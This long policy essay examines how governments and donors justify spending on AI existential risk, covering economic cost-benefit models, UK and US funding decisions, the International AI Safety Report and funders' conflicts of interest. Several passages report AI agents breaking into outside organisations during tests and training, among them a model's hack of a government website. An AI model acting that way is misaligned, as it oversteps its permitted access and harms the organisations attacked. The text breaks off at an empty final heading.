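With the units corrected, Jones's model still supports very large spending on AI risk if the typical AI researcher is right about the danger. In the survey he cites, of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, the model's optimal spending is about 8% of GDP. The model no longer supports very large spending at Jones's 1%, the cautious figure that was supposed to persuade sceptics.

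### How much risk is worth taking?

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and must choose between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the economy. If its goals are good, consumption grows by 30% a year, and if they are bad, everyone dies immediately.

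In their baseline, the planner should accept the second future only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The planner discounts future welfare at 3% a year, and the parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses its value is set at 1.5. At that setting, welfare has an upper limit, however wealthy people become. People in the model are already close to the limit, so faster growth would add little to their welfare, while they would lose nearly all of it in an extinction.

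This parameter affects the result more than any estimate of the danger does. If it is 1, welfare has no ceiling and the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of extinction. If it is 2, the limit falls to about 0.001%. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of how people treat risks to their own income find such values. But they admit it is unclear whether those findings apply to how much existential risk humanity should accept.

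The tolerable risk also depends on a less visible assumption about the minimum consumption needed to survive. The model measures consumption in multiples of that minimum, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much. If average consumption is $47,000 a year, this means a person could survive on $1 a year. With a minimum of $1,000 a year and the same equations, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28% to about 9%. Many experts' estimates of the risk still exceed that limit, but meeting it would no longer require near-perfect safety.

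Growiec and Prettner also calculate what society would pay to remove the risk. Here they set the parameter to 1, because at higher values the planner would give up almost all consumption. Removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. By the same formula, removing a 1% chance would be worth about 19%, and removing a 0.1% chance about 2%. These figures are the most that removing the risk completely could be worth, and the model doesn't consider whether anyone can do that.

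They go too far in claiming that society should pay at least 10% of consumption even on the very low estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the danger. That calculation assumes that AI has already taken over, then gives it a 1% chance of having bad goals and a 1% chance of going wrong later. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%, so somebody who held that view would pay at most about 0.2% of consumption.

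### Changing the guesses tenfold

All three studies take the probability of catastrophe from outside their models. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates and compare them with surveys and forecasts. Jones chose 1% as a cautious benchmark. Growiec and Prettner divide p(doom) into four probabilities: that AI able to do all human work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are bad from the start, and that good goals go wrong later. Nobody had asked experts for these four numbers, so Growiec and Prettner made up values that matched well-known people's overall estimates.

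Experts had even less to do with the figures for how much spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley supply the 0.1 percentage points themselves. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Jones picked his effectiveness figure without citing evidence, and Growiec and Prettner don't need such a figure. So experts have to some extent endorsed the view that there is a problem, but not the claim that spending would reduce it by the amounts in these models.

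The table shows the effect of changing each guess tenfold. The figures for Shulman and Thornley's package are based on the assumption that it would remove the same share of the risk however large the risk is.

| Result | Starting values | Risk ten times lower | Risk ten times higher | Spending a tenth as effective | Spending ten times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley: benefit of the $400 billion package | $646 billion | $65 billion | $6.5 trillion | $65 billion | $6.5 trillion |
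| Jones: best share of GDP | 15.8% | 0% | about 40% | 0% | about 5% |
| Jones, with units matched | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 0% | about 2% |
| Growiec and Prettner: most worth paying to remove a 10% risk, as a share of consumption | 87.5% | 19% | nearly all | 19% | already a complete cure |

If either guess is ten times too high, the package costs more than it is worth on its cautious assumptions, and the country in Jones's model should spend nothing. On Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumptions, the package is still worth its cost after a tenfold cut, with a benefit of about $805 billion. At least for effectiveness, their guess is more likely to be ten times too high than ten times too low, because a reduction ten times larger than their cautious figure would remove more than half of all the catastrophic risk they count.

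The studies' estimates of effectiveness also differ. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure, each $1 billion lowers the risk by one chance in 400,000 on average. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers it by about one in 9 million. The comparison isn't exact, because Shulman and Thornley's package is mostly for pandemics and nuclear war. But the break-even point for the United States, one in 3.3 million, lies between the two, so whether the spending is worthwhile depends on which guess is closer. Neither study has the evidence to settle that.

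### Are such precise answers misleading?

Critics have noticed that the results depend heavily on how effective spending is. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, asked how much risk reduction per dollar Jones had assumed. The commenter doubted that spending reliably lowers the risk, since many people working on AI safety accuse others in the field of making matters worse. None of the three models allows safety spending to increase the risk. If some of it does, the average dollar could reduce risk far less than a dollar spent on the best projects, or even increase it.

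Jones says he doesn't know the exact figure, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." He also offers a comparison that doesn't depend on his model. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%. He admits nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid death, but in 2020 they could see the disease spreading and had some idea of how staying at home would help.

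Two economists who discussed Jones's paper were fairly sympathetic to it. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, pointed to "huge uncertainty" about the model's parameters, but argued that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, thought that, given the experts' forecasts, it "seems incontrovertible" that society should invest significantly. A reader who distrusts those forecasts has no reason to accept this conclusion.

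Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates "need not be perfectly accurate", because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. This is a good answer for a small programme. A minister can approve $10 billion without knowing whether the risk from AI is 1% or 5%, because the spending is justified if it removes just 1/650 of the lower risk. But the argument is weak when the proposal is to spend a large share of GDP, because changing one guess in Jones's model can move the best level of spending from zero to 15.8% of GDP. His model also assumes that somebody could use the money. One per cent of US GDP is over $310 billion a year, and Coefficient Giving already finds that staff time is the main limit on its AI budget of about $1 billion.

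Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk would be acceptable rather than predicting how much there is. Readers can compare this limit with their own estimate of the risk, but the limit rests on assumptions about welfare that few readers could check. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses a newer model to look for questions whose answers don't depend on the probability of catastrophe. One is whether an AI company should take computing power for safety research from its customers or from its work on more capable models. The dividing line between these two choices is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 75%. Gan still describes the numerical results as resting on "risk judgments", but a regulator can use this one without knowing which judgment is right.

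A government also has to decide whether to pay for a benefit that it shares with every other country. Jones doesn't specify who would spend the money, and Chevalier suggests extending the model to national governments acting for their own citizens. The United States would fund the $10 billion AI programme if it lowered the risk by one chance in 65,000. An equally rich country of 3.3 million people, counting only its own citizens, would need a reduction of one in 650 to justify the same programme. Small countries therefore have good reason to let larger ones pay, and even the largest will spend too little. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would cost the United States more than it was worth, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

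## How governments have decided to fund work on AI risk

A private donor can pay for a project that looks strange to others. Karnofsky and Tuna were willing to trust a programme officer completely with a tenth of a budget. Ministers who spend tax money have less freedom. Opposition politicians will ask why the money didn't go to hospitals, auditors will check whether officials followed a sensible process, and companies that dislike a regulation can challenge it in court. These people may not share the minister's view of AI, but support from recognised experts gives them a reason they can accept without settling the arguments themselves.

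Governments have to defend even ordinary research budgets. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the British government had to give a committee a more detailed breakdown of £86 billion of research spending. A programme to guard against a danger that has never occurred is harder to defend than most of that spending.

### Britain's £100 million

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave the taskforce the job of "accelerating the UK's capability" in these models. According to New Electronics' *UK government announces £100m investment in AI foundation models*, the taskforce would spend the money on computing infrastructure and on AI for public services, with the first pilots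 due within six months. MacLellan and Ravikumar reported for Reuters that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, justified the funding by economic growth, better-paid jobs and advances in healthcare and security. He also said he wanted AI to be safe, but the plan was mostly to help Britain build and use it.

By June the taskforce had a different job. The UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research", still with an initial £100 million. In the weeks before, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the statement on extinction. Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, had published an essay in April urging those companies to slow down.

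The order of events suggests that experts and company leaders influenced the purpose of the money but not the amount. Ministers had settled on £100 million when their main aim was still to catch up with American companies. Sunak's interest in AI safety probably mattered too, since he was planning an international summit on it for that autumn. Another prime minister could have heard the same warnings and not changed the taskforce.

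In September the taskforce appointed an advisory board. It included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI. These experts joined five months after the government committed the money, so they could only advise on how to use it.

The British government modelled its AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines, and gave it similar freedom to act quickly. The Vaccine Taskforce had ordered several vaccines before anybody knew which would work, much as a hits-based funder would. Clinical trials then showed within months which orders had been good ones, but the AI taskforce had no comparable test of its decisions.

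### What ministers have said since

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A month later the UK government launched a £5 million fund for research on misuse and system failures, arguing that it would protect national security, raise public confidence and lead more people to use AI.

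The institute's long-term budget also came from a growth programme. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the £240 million budget was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The science department's plans (DSIT, 2025) gave the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2030 to "maintain current operations", which was a cut even before inflation. The £240 million was about 0.4% of the department's planned research budget for those four years, and about a sixth of what the Met Office, the national weather service, would receive.

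DSIT did not publish a cost-benefit estimate for the institute in those plans. It cited a general finding that each pound of public research spending produces £8 of net benefits in the long run. This is an average for all public research, so it gives no reason to fund AI model testing over other research, such as weather forecasting. Departments usually prepare a business case for spending of this size but don't always publish it, so officials may have seen something more specific.

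A specific case for the institute would not be hard to write. If Britain values preventing a death at £2 million, preventing the deaths of all 69 million people in the country would be worth £138 trillion. Spending £240 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by at least one in 575,000. An official would still have to persuade an auditor that the institute could do this. The economists' models relied on the same guess about effectiveness, which the department avoids by using a general figure for research.

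In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. If the institute receives it over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. The package also included £165 million for a biosecurity programme, of which £100 million was for a laboratory that would use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models.

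Incidents involving AI models are the most likely reason for the change. A year earlier, the department had planned only to keep the institute running. Since then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations during tests and training. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* discussed the new funding alongside these incidents, which included an OpenAI model's hack of an Australian government health statistics website. Two days before the announcement, organisations around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. This happened too late to determine the size of the package, but it can't have weakened the Treasury's case for it.

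According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget on 28 October gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate cases in which AI agents go rogue. This was the clearest response to the incidents. The Budget also gave an additional £140 million to a state fund that invests in British AI companies, slightly more than the institute got.

Industrial policy was still part of the government's case. In the HM Treasury announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about cyberattacks, biological threats and the danger of relying on technology built overseas. The Chancellor, John Healey, promised to protect workers and the national interest. Neither mentioned extinction or cited a scientific assessment. Healey had been defence secretary when the department drew up its 2025 plans, so some of the increase may reflect a new Chancellor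 with a background in security.

### How the National Risk Register handles AI

The British government compares dangers in its National Risk Register. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario and take advice from outside experts. They then score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for deliberate attacks. A likelihood below 0.2% scores 1, and one above 25% scores 5. For impact, officials consider deaths, economic losses, damage to essential services and several other kinds of harm.

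A severe pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which puts it near the top of the register. This ranking has helped make pandemics hard for ministers to ignore, although a high score does not guarantee funding.

The register's scales don't suit extinction risks. The top impact score starts at around 1,000 deaths, so an event that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everybody would both get a 5. Similarly, a danger with a chance of one in 600 and one with a chance of one in 10 million both get a 1 for likelihood. Two risks can therefore occupy the same square on the register even when their probability multiplied by their harm differs enormously.

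AI didn't get a score of its own in the 2023 and 2025 editions of the register. The government treated it as a chronic risk, one that develops gradually and makes other dangers worse, and since 2025 it has covered such risks in a separate analysis. That classification is reasonable for disinformation or job losses, but it fits less well with a sudden loss of control over an AI system, which would be acute if it happened at all. The agent break-ins of 2026 were also acute, though far too small to count as catastrophes. The register is therefore little help to a minister choosing between AI safety and flood defences, and the institute's budget has grown without guidance from it.

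### Who chooses the Alignment Project's grantees

The AI Security Institute gives grants to outside researchers through the Alignment Project. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding in the United States, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. The project says its fund is now over £27 million and lists 15 backers besides the institute: public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia; the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; and foundations and investors.

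When ministers launched the fund, they could cite an expert from within government. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) quoted Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, who called alignment one of the most "urgent and under‑resourced challenges of our time." Irving knows the field very well, and Coefficient Giving has since backed his new organisation with up to $160 million, but his institute would run the fund, so his endorsement was not independent evidence for it. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, gave the simpler reason that AI already outperformed people at some tasks and Britain needed it to act in the country's interests.

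The project offers three kinds of help: grants, computing power (including £5 million of credits from Amazon Web Services) and investment for companies with commercial ideas. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to The Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute describes how it chose the first grantees:

1. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
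2. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101.
3. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets.
4. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

The institute's own staff did most of the selecting. The first stage eliminated about 700 applicants and the expert review only 41. About 13% of proposals reached the experts, and 59% of those succeeded. This is normal when a funder has many applicants, and the staff probably include some of the best-qualified people in any government. But an unusual idea they didn't like would never have reached an outside reviewer.

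The project also has an advisory board, to which the UK government appointed Bengio, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. The government says the advisory board guides the project, which is different from choosing individual grantees.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In February 2026 it told Business Today that its money would not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and would only pay for more of the projects that had passed it. The arrangement appeals to governments because outside money makes a small public programme look like an international consensus. But a long list of funders is weaker evidence of expert support than it appears, since a company can join to improve its reputation and a foundation can join because others have.

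Expert judgement influenced this fund more than it did the institute's general budget. Experts wanted alignment research specifically, which few ministers would have thought of, and they helped choose who would do it. The cost was also modest. The first 60 projects would average £450,000 each if they used up the entire fund.

### The American law that asked for a number

In the United States, Congress ordered an assessment before it decided on any spending. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act began as a bill to set up a committee of federal agencies, which would examine everything that might destroy human civilisation and propose better ways to assess those threats, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The Congressional Budget Office's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) found that the bill would have an insignificant effect on revenue, and did not estimate what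 agencies would have to spend to carry it out. In December 2022, Congress passed a different version as part of the annual defence bill and gave the assessment to the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

In Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, Congress asked for "expert estimates" of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It asked for the same estimates for each of the worst threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible". Legislators began work on the provision before ChatGPT appeared and well before the open letters of 2023, so public alarm about AI can't explain why they wrote it.

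The department asked the research organisation RAND to do the work. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six threats. The last column of the table gives the chance over 30 years where it can be calculated from RAND's figures with simple arithmetic.

| Threat | Likelihood in RAND's summary | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | about 1 in 500 |
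| Large asteroid or comet | One impact in about 10 million years | about 1 in 330,000 |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | – |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of over 4°C | – |
| Pandemic | Natural pandemics will increase; little evidence on engineered ones | – |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | – |

Willis and colleagues described how each of six threats might unfold, what it would damage and where somebody could intervene, rather than concentrating on probabilities. They did so partly because, for new or poorly understood dangers, they had low confidence in probability estimates "from any source for the foreseeable future", including carefully structured surveys of experts. They also thought that ranking such different threats by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal."

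They were probably right that a single figure for AI would have looked more reliable than it was. But they reported the estimates for nuclear war, even though a budget official can learn almost nothing from a range of negligible to over 80%. With a similar range for AI, Congress would have seen how far experts disagreed. It might also have seen whether even the sceptics' figures were high enough to justify some spending, which Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument depends on.

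The RAND report still recommends that the federal government fund research to reduce the uncertainty, and that it choose measures that work reasonably well in many scenarios over the best one for a single forecast. For example, it suggests keeping the ability to modify or roll back an AI system after something goes wrong. This would be useful whether the system had pursued its own goals, been hacked or contained a bug, so an agency can justify it without knowing how likely each of these is. The approach works well for cheap precautions, but it doesn't help an agency decide whether to spend $10 million or $10 billion, because that depends on how likely the disaster is.

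Willis and colleagues also advised governments to develop plans and strategies when adequate evidence supports an assessment. They placed unaligned AI with human-level abilities among the threats with the poorest evidence, and said that catastrophic risk from AI was the only one of the six threats for which no technical or logistical options yet existed. Following their advice would mean researching AI risk first and planning for it later, which is sensible if there is time. This resembles Karnofsky's position in 2011, when he held off funding AI safety until there was better evidence.

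In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy which legal and policy measures were most promising, because the effectiveness of such measures "remains uncertain". They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Governments have collected far more opinions on whether AI is dangerous than on what would help, so the study fills a gap, although 24 people is a small group.

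### Grants, rules and a change of president

US federal grants for AI safety research have been small. In 2023 the National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for work on safe AI systems, in a programme that Open Philanthropy helped pay for. The agency chose the projects through its usual peer review, and lent its reputation to a problem that a private donor had already decided to fund. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the federal institute that tests AI models. The next month it called for more research on controlling and understanding AI, in a strategy whose main purpose was to win a technological race with China.

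The history of the cost-benefit rules shows even more clearly how much depends on who is in office. Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. It doesn't govern research grants, but it would affect a rule requiring AI companies to test their models. The 3% and 7% discount rates that agencies use come from the 2003 version. The White House budget office replaced that version after public comment, external peer review and a review by other agencies (OMB, 2023). The new default rate was 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in the late 22nd century.

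A lower discount rate makes protecting later generations look much more worthwhile. A benefit of $1 billion in 50 years is worth about $372 million today at 2%, but only $34 million at 7%. The rate matters less for a catastrophe expected soon. A dollar of benefit in ten years is worth 82 cents today at 2% and 51 cents at 7%, which is a small difference compared with the tenfold disagreements about how dangerous AI is.

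Experts disagreed about the revision. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers, supported updating the rules, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. Kenkel objected that the draft departed in important ways from standard cost-benefit analysis. The new rules had applied to proposed regulations since March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In early 2025 the new administration rescinded them and brought back the 2003 version, which it could do without refuting the reviewers. The rescinded guidance had gone through months of expert review and lasted just over a year.

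The assessment required by Congress is harder to end, because repealing the requirement takes another law, but it is slow. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security* says the first report was due within a year of December 2022, with another every ten years. As of late 2026, the next one is about seven years away, and the last one predates almost all the incidents in which AI agents have attacked real organisations. American policy on AI risk has followed each administration's priorities much more closely than any official estimate of the danger.

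### A shared statement of what experts think

The International AI Safety Report is meant to give governments an agreed account of the science. Countries at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 asked for it, and Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute organise it.

Governments have less control over the International AI Safety Report than over major UN climate reports, whose summaries their delegates approve line by line. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominate someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio and the independent specialists who write the report decide what it contains. A minister therefore can't remove an inconvenient finding. The weakness of this arrangement is that no government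 has committed itself to the conclusions.

The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts without putting them to a vote. On the danger that people will lose control of AI, the 2025 edition reported that some experts consider it implausible, others consider it likely, and a third group thinks it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This description is honest and far more useful to an official than an open letter, which records only the people who agreed to sign. But it leaves out how many experts hold each view and how well each group knows the subject, so ministers can quote whichever group supports their position on funding.

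The report also avoids recommending particular policies, which probably helps it keep the cooperation of governments that want different things. A finance ministry can learn from it that experts take a risk seriously and what research exists on reducing that risk, but not whether £120 million is the right amount for a testing institute or whether a particular group of researchers deserves a grant.

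The report's influence on budgets has been hard to see. DSIT didn't cite it in its 2025 spending plans, and the ministers who announced the new money in October 2026 didn't mention it in their statements. Officials who advised them may well have read it, and the institute that received the money helps produce it. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, so some of the same expertise reaches the government by another route. If ministers wanted the report to guide spending, they could also ask its authors how many of them think each kind of safety research would reduce the risk, and by roughly how much.

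## Critics: dependent experts, interested donors and neglected present harms

Governments and private donors consult many of the same people about AI risk. Critics object that a few wealthy donors paid to build the field these people work in. They also point out that some of these donors own shares in AI companies. Many critics would rather the money went to addressing harms that AI is causing now.

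### Did the donors pay for the agreement?

The policy analyst David Wojick argues in *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All* that effective altruists give money to action groups, which "then raise the alarm they are being funded to address". If he is right, a donor who relies on these groups' warnings is mostly relying on the opinions of earlier donors.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) made a more careful version of the argument in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these sustain a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, finds online forums about AI and the future, and decides to work on AI risk.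 The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Such a person could easily become one of the experts a donor consults. Donors have paid for much of this route. Over the past decade they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

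Funding can produce agreement among experts without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a foundation funds only researchers who already think AI could cause extinction. All of them will say the danger is real whether or not it is, so a donor learns nothing new about it from a letter signed by a hundred of them.

The objection is weaker on the question of which approach to fund, because experts who depend on the same donors disagree about it publicly. Many of them work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's answers from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that he called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for it.

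### Adding up the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, has spent years mapping who funds whom in AI risk work. In 2023 she estimated that donors had given $500 million to grow the field, a figure UnHerd cites. By November 2025 her total was over $1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used that total to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. The total on her October 2026 map is about $2.9 billion.

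These totals combine very different things. According to Fortune, the mapping covers hundreds of think tanks, nonprofits and futurists, and counts money for studying the risk as well as for reducing it. Funding for a laboratory that tests models and for a campaign to ban them can therefore count toward the same total. The donors are also a mixed group, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt's list of publications includes an article about a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute. If the newest total includes that donation at full value, the donation makes up almost a quarter of it.

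A rival, much less careful map comes from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, which claims that a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and has public pledges of another $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, calls the New York Post's account of these figures deceptive. By late 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna had given just over $4 billion across all the causes they support, with the largest share going to global health. The $5.9 billion figure therefore probably includes a good deal of money unrelated to AI.

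A donor can use an accurate map of funding ties to see which endorsements come from the same source and count them only once, but the map can't show what the recipients would have believed without the money.

### Experts whom the donors didn't pay

The idea that machines might escape human control long predates the donors who now fund work on it. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines pursuing purposes we hadn't really intended. Geoffrey Hinton built his career in universities and at Google, which he left in 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

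The large survey of AI researchers that Jones used in his model is also some evidence of independent concern. AI Impacts, which ran it, has taken money from Open Philanthropy, but it invited researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, regardless of their views on extinction. Only about 15% answered, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Still, most respondents had no reason to please a donor that funds AI safety work.

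All of this supports only the claim that there is a problem. The people who know enough to judge a particular grantee mostly work in AI safety, and many of them have received, or hope to receive, money from Coefficient Giving. So independent endorsement is hardest to find for the decisions where donors need it most.

Defenders also reply that interested bodies pay for most research in other fields. Drug companies fund many trials of their own products, and governments with energy policies to defend fund most climate science. The reply is fair, but money does affect results in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report that the product worked. Safeguards in medicine include registering trials in advance and letting regulators examine the data. Climate scientists can compare their forecasts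 with measured temperatures. Other researchers can repeat many experiments on AI models, but they can't check an estimate of the chance of extinction against any measurement.

AI safety researchers have also given up some of the available checks on their work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Many researchers instead post their findings online, often on forums where most readers share their worries about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their materials and the results of attempts to disprove their claims, so that outsiders can challenge them. A funder could easily require this of its grantees.

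Sceptical experts may have interests too, because AI companies employ or fund a large share of computer scientists. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press piece by the editors of the journal issue that carried Ahmed's article, raises the concern that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer scientists can publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers.

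### The $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit about 15 months old. This was 60 times what it had given MIRI a few months earlier. OpenAI's backers had already announced pledges of $1 billion, so it wasn't obviously short of money. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he could influence its approach to safety.

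Open Philanthropy disclosed its ties to OpenAI in the grant announcement. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the four technical advisers who had reviewed MIRI's work, now worked at OpenAI. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Critics soon noticed that Open Philanthropy had treated MIRI and OpenAI differently. All four advisers on the MIRI grant leaned towards machine learning, the approach that MIRI doubted. OpenAI was betting on machine learning, but Open Philanthropy didn't appear to have consulted any comparable advisers who were inclined to doubt that approach. One critic of deep learning defended the OpenAI grant as a good idea, but conceded that the public explanation for it didn't reflect well on Open Philanthropy.

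The friendships probably helped make the grant possible, since a stranger with $30 million might not have been offered a seat on the board, so it is hard to say that Karnofsky should have withdrawn. But he could have asked two or three people with no ties to OpenAI to argue against the grant, and published what they wrote. Open Philanthropy had used twelve reviewers for a much smaller sum.

The seat proved less valuable than the funder had presumably hoped. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it the same year. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within a week and Toner lost her seat. The donors didn't profit from the grant either, because Moskovitz, Tuna and their foundation own no part of OpenAI, according to Forbes India.

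### Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic

The couple's stake in Anthropic raises a more lasting problem. Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, soon after the Amodeis and others left OpenAI to start it. Forbes India estimated that his shares were worth $500 million in November 2025. Early that year the couple moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

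That perception returned in September 2026, when the writer Kevin Bass published a long accusation on X and called for a Congressional investigation. He argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares support Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Berger wrote that the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient Giving.

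METR is partly protected from pressure by AI companies because it refuses their money, though they give it a lot of free access to their models. It had also announced $71 million of new commitments in six months, so it should be able to survive offending a company. None of the reported evidence shows that it has softened a finding.

The transfer removed the couple's personal motive, but the foundation still has a financial interest. According to Protos, Forbes put the upper limit of the donated stake at 0.8% of Anthropic. A stake that size would be worth about $12 billion at the listing price, and a 10% fall in the shares would cost the foundation more than Coefficient Giving is expected to spend on AI risk this year. A damaging report from METR could cause such a fall. Outsiders can't tell how large the interest is, because Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't list Anthropic by name.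 The foundation could publish the figure and commit to selling the shares on a fixed schedule.

Tallinn has similar ties. He led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and attends its board meetings as an observer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter article, reports that he is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, and that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its method. It acknowledges that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest the group isn't simply friendly, but argues that a drug company's early investor would have to disclose such an arrangement whatever the ratings were, which seems a reasonable standard.

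The problem will grow as Anthropic's founders and employees give away the shares they have pledged. Stan calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A donor who joined Anthropic because it seemed the safest company will naturally like applicants who share that view, even if the donor isn't trying to protect the share price.

### The case for present harms

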